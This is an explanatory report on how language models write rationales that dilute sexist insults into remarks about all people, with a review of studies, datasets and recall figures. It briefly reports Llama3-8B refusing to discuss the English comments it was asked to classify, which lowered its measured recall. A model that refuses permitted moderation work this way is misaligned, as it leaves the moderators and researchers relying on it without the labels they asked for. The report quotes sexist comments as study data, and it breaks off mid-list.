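# How language models dilute sexist insults by treating them as remarks about everyone

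## What a model is asked to judge in a sexist statement

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge whether a social media post is sexist. Platforms and researchers use them to screen comments and label data, and often ask for a short explanation along with the answer. That explanation, or rationale, can wrongly treat a claim about women as a claim about everyone, even when each step sounds reasonable. For example, a comment under a news story about a female minister might read, "She cried in the meeting. Women can't handle pressure." A model might reply that plenty of people, men and women alike, find pressure hard, that the comment describes an ordinary human reaction, and that it is therefore not sexist.

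This shift has no standard name. This report uses "dilution" for a rationale that recasts a statement aimed at women as one about all people or both sexes. It uses "individualisation" for the opposite error, in which a rationale reduces an insult against women to personal dislike or a quarrel with one person. Direct evidence of dilution is thin. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a model excusing an Italian comment that called a woman an anorexic liar, on the ground that anorexia affects both sexes, but the paper does not name the pattern or count how often it occurs. Why dilution is an error depends on how the people who label such comments define sexism.

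### Definitions and their target

Sexism has no agreed definition, as the Council of Europe acknowledged in its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2019)1* (2019). The recommendation defines it as any act, words, image or practice that is based on the idea that a person or group "is inferior because of their sex" and has the purpose or effect of causing one of several harms, such as violating someone's dignity or reinforcing gender stereotypes. This definition covers men too, although the Council adds that sexism affects women and girls disproportionately.

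Annotation guidelines, the instructions for people who label posts by hand, are often narrower. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) defines sexist content as abuse directed at women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with something else about them, as with abuse of Black women or Muslim women. *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026), which labels Spanish-language videos, uses a wider definition that includes prejudice based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

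Definitions of "misogyny" also vary. Kirk and colleagues use the word only for expressions of hate towards women, and use "sexism" to cover subtler prejudice as well. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (Deligianni, Horne and Doumas, 2026) treats the two terms as interchangeable, since psychologists tend to use "sexism" for the whole range. Muti and colleagues (2024) define misogyny as a property of social environments, in which hostile or benevolent reactions keep down women who seem to break patriarchal norms. These differences make datasets hard to compare, but they matter less for dilution because the harm falls on women in all three accounts.

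Hate speech is a broader category that overlaps with both. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse that targets a protected group, or targets its members because they belong to it. The protected characteristics are age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Because sex is on the list, abuse of women for being women is hate speech under this definition.

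Under most of these definitions, a statement is sexist if it demeans or restricts a woman, or women in general, because of their sex. The person or group it demeans or restricts is its target, and the correct label depends heavily on that target. In HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Röttger and colleagues wrote for hate speech detectors, "You make me sick" is non-hateful. "You women make me sick" expresses the same disgust but is hateful because it names a protected group. "Artists are parasites to our society" is non-hateful because artists are not a protected group. *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for sexism. Its codebook separates attacks on people because of their sex from messages that are merely rude, such as "Are you fucking stupid?"

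The same thing happens with real posts. Kirk and colleagues had annotators mark comments whose abuse was aimed mainly at a group other than women, as in racism or antisemitism. By majority vote, that mark applied to 2,098 of the 15,146 comments labelled "not sexist", or roughly one in seven. A model that gets the target wrong can therefore reason soundly from that point and still reach the wrong answer.

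A statement's target can differ from its grammatical subject. Deligianni and colleagues list "Men and women are already equal" among their examples of misogyny. On its face, the sentence is about both sexes and insults neither. They include it because it denies the inequality that women face, and so works against women who try to describe it. Readers may dispute that example, but Kirk and colleagues likewise count denial of discrimination as a form of sexism. A model therefore has to judge whom a statement works against, using more than the nouns in it.

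The guidelines also don't depend on what the speaker meant. Kirk and colleagues chose not to sort sexism by motive because intent is hard to gauge, especially without context. Deligianni and colleagues object to definitions based on intended harm because annotators would have to speculate, and because such definitions miss people who are sexist without meaning to be. They want annotators to look instead for known beliefs about women and the ways a text can express them.

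### Insults that stay unstated

Such a belief is easy to find when the text states it, as in "Women are pigs", an example from Kirk and colleagues' guidelines. This is explicit sexism. Implicit sexism expresses the belief indirectly, through stereotype, sarcasm, insinuation or a patronising compliment. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from earlier work on abusive language, which describes implicit abuse as language that "does not immediately imply or denote abuse". *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a post saying that a woman's most sacred duty is to be a homemaker and mother. The post contains no slur, and some readers would take it as praise.

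Implicit cases are common. Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights*, state that misogyny shows itself more often this way than in openly hostile language. They are also where people disagree most. Guo and colleagues took the two categories of Kirk and colleagues' data that they considered implicit, 2,140 comments in all, and checked how often the three annotators had failed to agree. For "animosity", which covers subtle stereotypes and backhanded compliments, some disagreement arose on 45.1% of comments. For "prejudiced discussion", which covers denying or excusing discrimination, the figure was 51.2%. Backhanded compliments alone reached 72.5%. (The subset is a rough one. It includes 910 comments that use gendered slurs casually, which few people would call subtle.)

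To judge an implicit remark, a reader has to supply what it leaves unstated. In 2024, Muti and colleagues used the example "we shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women" in their instructions to both annotators and models. Nothing in the sentence describes women, but hiring more of them would lower the standards only if women were less qualified than men. That unstated belief is the implied assumption that makes the remark sexist. The annotators had to write down such assumptions by completing the sentence "This comment is sexist because it implies that ...".

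Muti and colleagues also describe the task in terms of argument. Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher, proposed in 1958 that everyday arguments have a few standard parts, including a claim, a reason for it, and a warrant, which is the premise that links the reason to the claim. Speakers usually leave the warrant out. In the hiring example, the claim is that hiring more women would lower the standards, and the warrant is that women are less qualified than men, which is also the implied assumption. In general, a warrant is narrower than an implied assumption, since it must link a particular reason to a particular claim, while an implied assumption can be anything the remark takes for granted. For example, "Woof woof", posted in reply to a story about a woman, hardly contains an argument that could have a warrant, but the annotators' instructions give it the implied assumption that she is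 a bitch.

Given a message with claim *c* and a set of possible warrants *W* = {*w*₁, …, *wₙ*}, the model must produce a suitable *w* and use it to decide whether the message is misogynistic. Very different warrants can fit the same message. For the hiring remark, one candidate is "women are less qualified than men". Another is "employers should hold every applicant to the same standard", which is unobjectionable and doesn't mention women. A model that writes down the second has diluted the remark before judging it. Similarly, Muti and colleagues note that in a post on women and sport, the generalisation that women do not understand sport separates misogyny from a personal attack.

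### Why anyone asks for reasons

A bare yes or no would avoid some of this trouble. Several groups of people want more than that.

In experiments with working content moderators, reported in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found that structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them. Explanations also matter to users whose posts are removed. Kirk and colleagues argue that unexplained labels leave these users confused and angry, and make mistaken removals harder to challenge. But a biased explanation may mislead readers, as De Grazia and colleagues note from earlier research on hate speech. A diluted rationale seems likely to do this, since it gives a busy moderator a fair-sounding reason to leave the post up.

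Researchers who build datasets would also benefit from a model that could reliably write out implied assumptions, because people do this slowly. Each of Muti and colleagues' annotators needed about two hours for 50 comments. Researchers also hoped that spelling out the assumptions would improve the model's verdicts. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, had helped with other reasoning tasks. A model that has written "women are less qualified than men" should then easily classify the comment as sexist.

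Auditors want to know by what standard a model is judging. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four models for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason for each sentence, and then compared the reasons. They treat a rationale as the model's stated criterion and do not assume that it reveals the computation behind the label. Likewise, a diluted rationale next to a wrong verdict shows that the two occur together, but not that one produced the other.

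### Scoring the verdicts

A model's verdict counts as wrong when it differs from the gold label, the answer that the dataset's human annotators settled on. In a set of 100 comments, say, the gold labels mark 40 as sexist and 60 as non-sexist, and a model flags 30 of the sexist comments and 6 of the others. Its recall, the share of sexist comments that it catches, is 30/40, or 0.75. Its false-negative rate, the share that it misses, is 10/40, or 0.25. These two rates always add up to one. The 6 false alarms don't affect either of them, but they give the model a false-positive rate, the share of non-sexist comments that it flags, of 6/60, or 0.10.

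If dilution changes four of the 30 correct catches to "not sexist", recall falls to 26/40, or 0.65, the false-negative rate rises to 0.35, and the false-positive rate doesn't change. Dilution lowers recall when it changes the verdict on a sexist comment, but so does every other kind of miss, so somebody has to read the rationales to identify it.

Four datasets supply most of the gold labels that matter here:

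- **ImplicIT-Mis** holds 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, which Muti and colleagues gathered between November 2023 and January 2024 from replies to news stories about women and from pages known to tolerate misogyny. One expert, who had herself been a target of misogyny, picked them by hand, and all of them are misogynistic.
- **SBIC+** holds about 2,400 English posts, again all misogynistic. The same team assembled it from two older collections and filtered out explicit slurs aimed at identity groups, although Crescenzi and colleagues later found that a good many slurs and crude jokes remained.
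- **EDOS** (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) is the dataset of Kirk and colleagues: 20,000 English comments from Reddit and Gab, about 24% of them sexist. Three trained annotators, all women, labelled each comment, and experts settled any case where the three were not unanimous.
- **HateCheck** holds 3,728 short English test cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 not, which mention women and six other protected groups. Five annotators checked each one, and Röttger and colleagues dropped the cases on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

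HateCheck's gold labels are less open to dispute than those in EDOS. HateCheck tries to leave out statements whose labels people would dispute, including humour, so a model's error is hard to blame on the label. EDOS keeps disputed comments and has experts decide how to label them. The 24% of EDOS comments labelled sexist doesn't show how common sexism is online, because Kirk and colleagues deliberately sampled places and keywords where they expected to find it. They cite estimates that abuse of all kinds may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of what people post.

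The first two datasets, ImplicIT-Mis and SBIC+, have a more basic problem. They contain no harmless comments, so they can measure only recall. A program that answered "misogynistic" to every input would score a perfect 1.0 on both. Crescenzi and colleagues report that a small model reached a recall of 0.966 on SBIC+, but the model might have recognized misogyny accurately or might have applied the label to almost everything, and results on SBIC+ can't show which. The same limit applies when testing a fix for dilution. An instruction that made a model treat every mention of women as an attack on women would appear to succeed completely on these two datasets. Its false positives would show up only on a dataset that includes harmless comments, such as EDOS or HateCheck.

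## The 2024 study that observed the pattern

Muti and colleagues noticed dilution while studying whether a language model could write down the implied assumption behind a misogynistic comment, and whether doing so would help it classify the comment. They tested this in Italian on ImplicIT-Mis and in English on SBIC+. Near the end of their analysis, they read comments that a model had classified correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. They discussed dilution there in one paragraph, with one example.

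### Models and prompts

The study used two small open models, Meta's Llama3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v02. They have about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Llama3's safety training sometimes makes it refuse to discuss hateful text, while the Mistral model has no such safeguard. Muti and colleagues also tried three models built for Italian on 50 comments, but dropped them because none could write a valid implied assumption.

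Each model worked under three conditions:

- **Verdict only:** the prompt asked whether the text was misogynous, and nothing else.
- **Implied assumption first:** the prompt asked for the text's implied assumptions, and then for a verdict based on them.
- **Toulmin warrant first:** the prompt asked for the text's claim and its implied warrant, step by step, and then for a verdict based on the warrant.

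Each condition had a zero-shot version, with no worked examples, and a few-shot version, with several. The few-shot verdict-only prompt had six examples, three misogynous and three harmless, while the two reasoning prompts had three each, all misogynous. In English these were the remark about lowering standards to hire women, a complaint about women discussing football, and "She must be on her period". The lack of harmless examples in the reasoning prompts probably pushed the model towards answering "yes", which is always the right answer on these two datasets. This difference could explain a rise in recall, but it makes a fall more surprising.

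### Recall with and without reasoning

Llama3-8B did best when it saw examples and gave only a verdict, catching 73.8% of the Italian comments and 71.9% of the English ones. Two older classifiers that other researchers had trained on labelled text caught 38.0% and 34.2%. The table shows recall for both language models in the few-shot versions.

| Condition | Llama3-8B, Italian | Llama3-8B, English | Llama3-8B, English, refusals counted as correct | Mistral-7B, Italian | Mistral-7B, English |
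|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.827 | 0.259 | 0.416 |
| Implied assumption first | 0.480 | 0.616 | 0.914 | 0.461 | 0.685 |
| Toulmin warrant first | 0.725 | 0.594 | 0.841 | 0.556 | 0.604 |

On the main figures, asking Llama3-8B to reason lowered its recall in both languages. The details are only weak evidence that reasoning made the model worse at spotting misogyny and that dilution is the reason.

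The largest fall is in Italian, from 0.738 to 0.480, when the prompt asked for an implied assumption. That is a net loss of about 289 comments out of 1,120. But Llama3-8B mostly ignored the request. Muti and colleagues report that it wrote an assumption for only 87 Italian and 71 English items, and otherwise went straight to the verdict. Even if all 87 Italian assumptions had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, they would account for less than a third of the fall. An answer with no rationale can't contain a diluted one. (A note in the paper's appendix says that answers counted as valid only when the model wrote the assumption. That can't be right for this figure, because 87 assumptions could not produce a recall above 0.08.)

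The Toulmin condition is a better test for Italian. Under it, recall fell only from 0.738 to 0.725, a net loss of about 15 comments.

Refusals complicate the English results, because the main figures treat a refusal, or a request for more context, as a verdict of "not misogynous". Llama3-8B always gave a verdict on the Italian posts, so the rule didn't affect those results, but it often refused to discuss the English ones. When Muti and colleagues counted refusals as correct instead, English recall rose rather than fell, from 0.827 for the verdict alone to 0.914 with an assumption and 0.841 with a warrant.

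Neither way of counting is satisfactory, since a refusal isn't a verdict. The gap between the two sets of figures implies that the model refused about 11% of posts in the verdict-only condition, 30% in the assumption condition and 25% in the Toulmin condition. Without the refusals, recall is roughly 0.81, 0.88 and 0.79. By this measure, asking for an assumption improved recall and asking for a warrant made little difference. Most of the apparent harm in English came from the model refusing more often.

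By contrast, Mistral-7B's recall rose in both languages when it was prompted to reason. The all-misogynous examples may explain part of that increase, but not all of it, because the zero-shot Toulmin prompt, which had no examples, also raised Mistral's Italian recall from 0.050 to 0.346. So the study doesn't show that reasoning generally makes models miss misogyny. If dilution did harm here, it did so in particular comments, which can't be identified from the recall figures.

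### The comments that flipped

To see what was going wrong, Muti and colleagues read 50 items in each language that Llama3-8B had classified correctly in the few-shot verdict-only condition and then misclassified when asked to reason. They saw a tendency to reduce a problem about gender to "the whole category of human beings", which played down the misogyny. Their one example is the Italian comment mentioned earlier:

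"Oggi sei felice anoressica bugiarda."

The 2024 study translates the Italian comment as "Today you are happy anorexic liar". The opening words, "Oggi sei felice", could be addressed to anyone, because "felice" (happy) has the same form for men and women. But "anoressica" (anorexic) and "bugiarda" (liar) are feminine, and the masculine forms are "anoressico" and "bugiardo". An Italian reader therefore knows from the grammar alone that the writer is insulting a woman, which the English translation doesn't show.

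The model's reply made four points, in this order:

1. Anorexia is a negative condition.
2. Lying is a negative behaviour.
3. The text is not misogynist.
4. Anorexia affects both men and women.

The comment called one woman an anorexic and a liar. The first two statements in the reply are unobjectionable, but they discuss a medical condition and a type of behaviour without mentioning her. The last statement refers to people again, this time to both men and women. Men can have anorexia, but the comment used the word to insult one woman and made no claim about who gets the illness. Muti and colleagues make much the same objection, and conclude that adding the statement about both sexes harmed the classification.

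The order of the reply makes that conclusion doubtful. A language model writes its answer from left to right, and here the verdict comes before the remark about both sexes, so the written remark can't have led the model to the verdict. The remark looks more like a justification added afterwards. If any written step misled the model, it was the pair of general statements at the start. The model may also have been treating the comment as gender-neutral before it wrote anything, but we can't tell from a single reply.

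The gold label is also open to some doubt. The feminine endings show that the target is a woman, but not that the insult is misogynistic, since a spiteful commenter could also call a man "anoressico bugiardo". The expert who collected the comment judged it misogynistic, probably because it attacks a woman over her body. The model clearly failed to identify the target, but how serious a mistake its verdict was depends on whether we accept the expert's judgement.

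A larger gap is that Muti and colleagues don't report how many items showed the tendency. It could have been five of the 50 in each language, or forty. They also don't say which of the two reasoning conditions the items came from, or whether a second person checked their interpretation. Muti's doctoral thesis, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), repeats the observation with the same example and again gives no count.

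Even a count of diluted rationales would need careful interpretation, because the sample included only comments whose verdicts had gone from right to wrong. Such a sample will contain a lot of bad reasoning whatever the cause. Nobody read the comments that went from wrong to right, or looked for diluted rationales among those the model classified correctly both times. If dilution is common in those groups too, it may do little harm.

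Flipped items are also easy to find when reasoning has almost no overall effect. If the model's errors in the Italian verdict-only and Toulmin conditions were unrelated, with recalls of 0.738 and 0.725, about 227 of the 1,120 comments would go from right to wrong and about 213 from wrong to right. The real errors surely overlap, so the true numbers are probably smaller. Still, anyone could collect 50 failures from such results even if reasoning caused none of them.

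### The check of 300 rationales

The 2024 study by Muti and colleagues looked at rationales more systematically, although it wasn't designed to find dilution. They first compared the models' assumptions and warrants with human-written ones, using three automatic scores. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much wording two texts share, while BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close they are in meaning. On all three, higher is better and 1 is a perfect match.

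The English BERTScores were between 0.81 and 0.83, which the team took as a sign that the models' answers were similar in content to the annotators'. The Italian scores were between 0.57 and 0.60. When the team compared the annotators' Italian assumptions with an expert's, the score was 0.685, so the models didn't differ from people dramatically more than people differed from each other. BLEU varied widely. Llama3-8B's few-shot warrants scored 0.871 in English and 0.261 in Italian. ROUGE-L stayed below 0.1 everywhere, partly because the models' answers were wordier than people's.

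The results were worse when the team read 150 Italian warrants from Llama3-8B and 150 English assumptions from Mistral-7B. Only 35% of the warrants and 52% of the assumptions passed, even though the team accepted any plausible answer when others were possible. A BERTScore above 0.8 evidently doesn't mean that a rationale is right. These scores would be especially poor at catching dilution, because changing "women are less qualified" to "people are less qualified" removes the sexism but replaces only one word.

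A correct verdict didn't guarantee a good rationale either. Muti and colleagues report that all of the correct Italian verdicts in this sample, and 37% of the correct English ones, were reached for the wrong reasons. The Italian figure is hard to accept because they also report that 32% of the Italian warrants led to a correct classification, and they treat only the other 68% as failures. If those 32% were valid, some of the correct verdicts must have had sound reasons behind them. The English figure doesn't have this problem, and it is high enough to show that recall is a poor measure of a model's reasoning.

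The team sorted the errors into seven classes, with 100 errors in Italian and 74 in English.

| Error class | Italian | English | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | 42 | 34 | A faulty conclusion that fits no other class |
| Lack of reference | 17 | 0 | The model doesn't know the person mentioned |
| Metaphorical and figurative language | 14 | 1 | The model misses a non-literal meaning |
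| Opposite intention | 12 | 9 | The rationale contradicts the message |
| Wrong translation | 10 | Not applicable | The model misreads Italian, dialect or slang |
| Denial of misogyny | 3 | 4 | The rationale is right but the verdict is "not misogynous" |
| Sarcasm and irony | 2 | 26 | The model takes a joke literally |

The seven error classes don't include dilution. Most cases would presumably fall under "wrong inference", the largest class in both languages, but that class holds every error that doesn't fit another one, so its size can't be used to estimate how common dilution is. The 300 rationales are also a different sample from the flipped comments, and the English rationales come from a different model.

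Two of the printed examples show individualisation instead. In one joke, a man complains that his wife gets angry when he calls her pet names, since apparently "sandwich making machine" is sexist. The model wrote that the text describes a personal interaction between the speaker and his wife and doesn't generalise about women. The other joke is about a bus driver whose ex has been hit by a bus. The model wrote that it concerned the speaker's own experiences and contained no assumptions about women or gender. The team classified the first case under sarcasm and the second under wrong inference.

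Some errors went in the opposite direction. Muti's thesis adds an example in which the comment was "their partner choices are quite questionable", and Llama3 supplied the warrant that women are more emotional than men, which the comment doesn't mention. She reads this as evidence that the model was repeating a familiar stereotype rather than reasoning from the text. That was the 2024 study's main conclusion about its models in general. It is a little hard to reconcile with dilution, since the same model could also drop women from a comment that insulted one.

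### Later work on the same question

The closest follow-up is a 2025 audit of nine models, in which Muti and colleagues asked what kind of misogyny a text expressed. They drew up 13 "social dynamics" from feminist research, such as victim blaming, double standards and expectations about beauty. Three annotators per language labelled 400 comments from ImplicIT-Mis and 500 posts from SBIC+, and marked the words that justified each label. People also found the task hard. In a pilot, their agreement on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.460 in English and 0.339 in Italian.

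Eight of the nine models were open and about the same size as those in the 2024 study. The ninth was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The audit scored each model by macro-F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a model's positive labels that are right) and averages the result over all categories.

| Zero-shot macro-F1 | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.134 | 0.216 |
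| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.091 | 0.105 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.155 |
| Always choosing the two commonest categories | 0.078 | 0.063 |
| Choosing at random | 0.077 | 0.072 |

GPT-4o-mini did best in both languages, but its scores were very low, and in English Llama3.1-8B did worse than random guessing. Examples or the full annotation guidelines helped Qwen, which reached 0.164 in English with the guidelines, but made GPT-4o-mini worse. The models often mistakenly matched words instead of meanings. For instance, they labelled "You can't blame them for being stupid" as victim blaming, apparently because the Italian word for blame appears in both the comment and the name of the category.

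The audit couldn't have fully reproduced the 2024 observation, because every category on the list is a form of misogyny and a model couldn't conclude that a text was harmless. But the team also asked GPT-4o-mini to explain what each text implied, and checked 100 answers per language by hand. The explanations were right in 76 English and 62 Italian cases, more often than the chosen categories were.

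Muti and colleagues found that some of the weaker answers gave explanations too general to show whether the model had understood the comment. One comment said of a woman that "like Elodie she stood on the freeway". Elodie is an Italian singer, and standing by the road is a euphemism for prostitution. GPT-4o-mini chose a correct category, "derogatory and belittling", but its explanation mentioned only a judgement or criticism of Elodie's behaviour or situation. The explanation reduces a specific sexual insult to a vague criticism, which resembles dilution, but it isn't dilution because it is still about a woman and never extends the remark to men.

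In 2026, Crescenzi and colleagues tested Llama3.1-8B on both datasets from the 2024 study. Their prompt also asked for an implied assumption before the verdict, and recall on the Italian comments was 0.838, far above the 0.480 of the 2024 study. They didn't run a verdict-only condition, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning helped, but it suggests that the 2024 collapse in Italian had more to do with that study's model and prompt than with asking for assumptions. They reused the seven error classes without adding one for dilution, and reported no cases of it.

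Studies of larger or newer models have found related errors but don't report dilution. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model missed subtle remarks, and in its reasoning it described phrases like "Mean Girls" as neutral and free of harmful language. It overlooked the gendered meaning but didn't describe the remark as applying to both sexes.

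In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) found nearly the opposite problem when they tested GPT-5.6 Terra on YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. The model flagged too many comments as sexist, including religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. Giving it the annotators' definition of sexism reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Smaller models that the team had trained for the task missed implicit sexism instead.

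The nearest match in recent models is individualisation. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave four models sentences that differed only in the group they named. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed the attack in the version about women in 30 sentence templates. In 22 of these, it denied that the sentence targeted a group or attributed it to personal feeling, although it had recognised an attack on a protected group when the same sentence named another group.

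## How a rationale loses the target

The anorexia reply is too short to show clearly how dilution works, so here is an invented English example. A local news site posts a video of a woman scraping a van against a gatepost, and someone comments, "Typical. Her husband should have parked it for her." The comment doesn't mention women in general, but bringing up her husband makes sense only if the commenter assumes that men park better than women.

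A model that dilutes the comment might answer: "The comment criticises poor parking. Poor parking is a common mistake, and men and women both misjudge tight spaces. The comment doesn't demean anyone because of their sex, so it isn't sexist."

### From the insult to the verdict

The answer involves four steps, each of which starts from the output of the one before.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
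| 1. Lift a trait out of the insult | "Typical. Her husband should have parked it for her." | She parked badly. |
| 2. Drop the person | She parked badly. | Bad parking |
| 3. State something true about the trait in general | Bad parking | Men and women both misjudge tight spaces. |
| 4. Apply the definition of sexism to that statement | Men and women both misjudge tight spaces. | Not sexist |

The model begins by summarising the comment as "she parked badly". This leaves out "typical" and the mention of the husband, which carry the implied assumption. The summary is still about a woman, so the target has not yet been lost. If the model stopped here and called the comment a criticism of one driver, it would be individualising the insult rather than diluting it.

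The rationale then stops mentioning the woman. English grammar makes this easy, because "she parked badly" can become "bad parking", which needs no subject. Once the trait is no longer tied to her, the model can attribute it to men and women in general, and the resulting statement is true. Finally, the model correctly applies a reasonable definition of sexism, but to its own general statement instead of the comment.

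This rationale contains no factual errors before the verdict, but it omits the husband mentioned in the original comment. A reader would notice the omission only by comparing the two.

The four steps are a reconstruction of what the argument requires, not a record of how the model reached its verdict. A model may skip or reorder them when it writes, as it did in the anorexia reply.

### Three forms of the general statement

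The general statement can take three forms. The simplest is "all people do this", as in "everyone scrapes a car sooner or later", which doesn't mention sex at all. Muti and colleagues seem to mean this form when they describe a tendency to reduce a gender problem to all human beings, although the one reply they print mentions men and women separately.

The error is harder to spot in a rationale such as "It affects both sexes", because it mentions women and so looks as if it covers them. The statement can also be true when a trait is much more common in one sex, or when people use it as an insult mainly against one sex. For example, "Men and women both misjudge tight spaces" would be true whether women scraped twice as many vans as men or half as many.

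A rationale that appeals to equal worth or equal rights relies on a moral principle rather than a fact about the trait. In the parking example, a model might write that all drivers deserve the same respect and that the comment is consistent with this. No statistic could prove that principle wrong. The model would also be crediting the commenter with a belief in equality that the comment doesn't express and arguably contradicts.

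The clearest examples of this appeal to equality come from a 2024 study by Guo and colleagues. They prompted eight models to explain why each of their 2,140 implicit EDOS comments was sexist, and also why it wasn't. The models included OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2, which newer systems have since replaced. Each argument had to draw on moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral judgement that lists six basic values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

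One comment complained that women, as 51% of the population, may hate the other 49%. LLaMA-2 defended it as recognising the "equal right of both genders" to hold and express opinions, which turns a complaint about women into a principle that covers everybody. Another comment called women "accessories". LLaMA-2 replied that the phrase recognised women's worth "as human beings". Guo and colleagues point out that this contradicts the comment. The second defence dilutes the insult less than the first, because it still names women and only changes what the comment claims about them. A third comment claimed that Black women's "female privilege" cancels out their disadvantage. Gpt-3.5-turbo answered that individuals deserve fair treatment and that privilege can exist across different groups.

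These defences show that the models could produce the argument, but not that they would do so without being asked. Guo and colleagues prompted them for a defence and listed equality among the values to use. Even so, Gpt-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr tended to defend a comment by citing proportionality, loyalty or authority, and relied on care and equality more when they criticised one. Claude-2, which Guo and colleagues also tried, declined to defend sexist comments.

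The requested defences were often competent. Human evaluators rated 87% of LLaMA-2's as very relevant to the comment, and 54% as very helpful for understanding why someone might see no sexism in it. (The ratings cover defences of every kind, so they don't show how persuasive the appeals to equality were.)

### Hypothesis: the model loses grammatical gender

One possible cause applies only to languages such as Italian, where an adjective's ending may be the only sign that the target is a woman, as in the anorexia comment. English adjectives have no such endings, so translation can remove that sign. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translated text, gives the example of "vecchia insegnante" (a woman) and "vecchio insegnante" (a man), which both become "old teacher".

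If a model handles Italian through internal representations that resemble English, it might lose that ending. The reference to a woman would then be gone before the model began to write, and a general remark about the trait would be a natural result. This is a hypothesis, and none of the evidence for or against it comes from tests on sexist comments. It has some initial plausibility for Llama 3, the model behind the anorexia reply, because Muti and colleagues note that only about 5% of its training data was in languages other than English, spread over more than 30 of them. The model also sometimes misread plain Italian, taking "la lagna di mezzanotte", a jibe about a midnight whine, as a reference to witches.

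The best support comes from Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They used the logit lens, which takes a model's internal state partway through its layers and finds the word closest to it. They had four models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each non-English word appeared in these intermediate states. In Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, it appeared for an average of 55% of words in Llama-3.1-70B and 68% in Mixtral-8x22B. Some of these words are spelled the same in both languages, and for those the test can't tell which language the model was using. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama they rarely appeared for words like "the" and "of". The insult in a comment is usually in content words such as nouns and verbs, so this pattern fits the hypothesis.

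But Schut and colleagues studied words that models were writing, not reading, and they didn't test Italian or look for gender. The logit lens also shows only the closest word, so an internal state that it decodes as "anorexic" could still hold the information that the person is a woman.

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it does hold such information. The researchers examined the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the base version of the model that wrote the anorexia reply. They trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties such as gender and tense from the model's internal activity. They then broke that activity into separate components, called features, and measured which ones the classifiers relied on. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 gendered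 languages they tested. When they removed the features that several languages shared, the classifiers' accuracy fell to near chance. This suggests that gender is still present halfway through the model, in a form shared across languages.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, also found less conversion to English than the hypothesis requires. They ran 400,000 parallel sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French through the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. In its first, middle and last layers, the representations of at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. This counts against the idea that the middle layers treat every input as English, though the result concerns the language of a sentence, not the sex of anyone it describes.

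*GRUFF* (2026), a study of German pronouns, reports that models almost always matched masculine and feminine nouns with the right traditional pronoun. But choosing the right pronoun is easier than judging an insult, and a model may not use grammatical gender for the harder task even when that cue is available.

That happened in *Is She Even Relevant?* by Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026). They trained a Dutch version of BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, and tracked how it represented gender. The model learned to separate male from female words by about its 20th pass through the training data. But when they gave it sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), the word for plumber often stayed on the male side of the model's internal gender scale, despite the "she" earlier in the sentence. The model had learned only Dutch, so English can't explain this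 failure.

It therefore seems unlikely that the model loses the gender entirely. It may still detect the feminine ending but give it too little weight when judging the comment. Neither possibility explains dilution in English examples like the parking comment, where "her" appears twice.

### Hypothesis: training rewards equal treatment

The other possible cause applies in any language. Developers train models not to discriminate, and they often measure success by whether a model treats groups the same. A model trained this way might check whether men also do what an insult accuses women of, and decide from that alone whether the insult is sexist. This too is a hypothesis, since none of the studies below counted diluted rationales.

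*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. The researchers use "difference awareness" for a model's ability to recognise when groups differ or when a fair answer should treat them differently. For instance, the American military draft has applied to men but not women, and a model that denies this is wrong, even if it sounds even-handed. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks with 40 components in total, and classed 32 of the components as tests that reward identical treatment. The review left out benchmarks for hate speech detection, so it describes fairness testing in general rather than the tests closest to sexist comments.

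They then built eight benchmarks of their own, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four concern facts, such as employment figures and law, and four concern values, such as which of two assumptions is more harmful. In each benchmark, the right answer to 1,000 questions is to single out one group, and the right answer to the other 1,000 is to treat both groups alike. If *A* is the number of times a model correctly singles out a group, and *F* is the number of times it singles one out when it should have treated both alike, the two scores are:

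- DiffAware = *A* / 1,000
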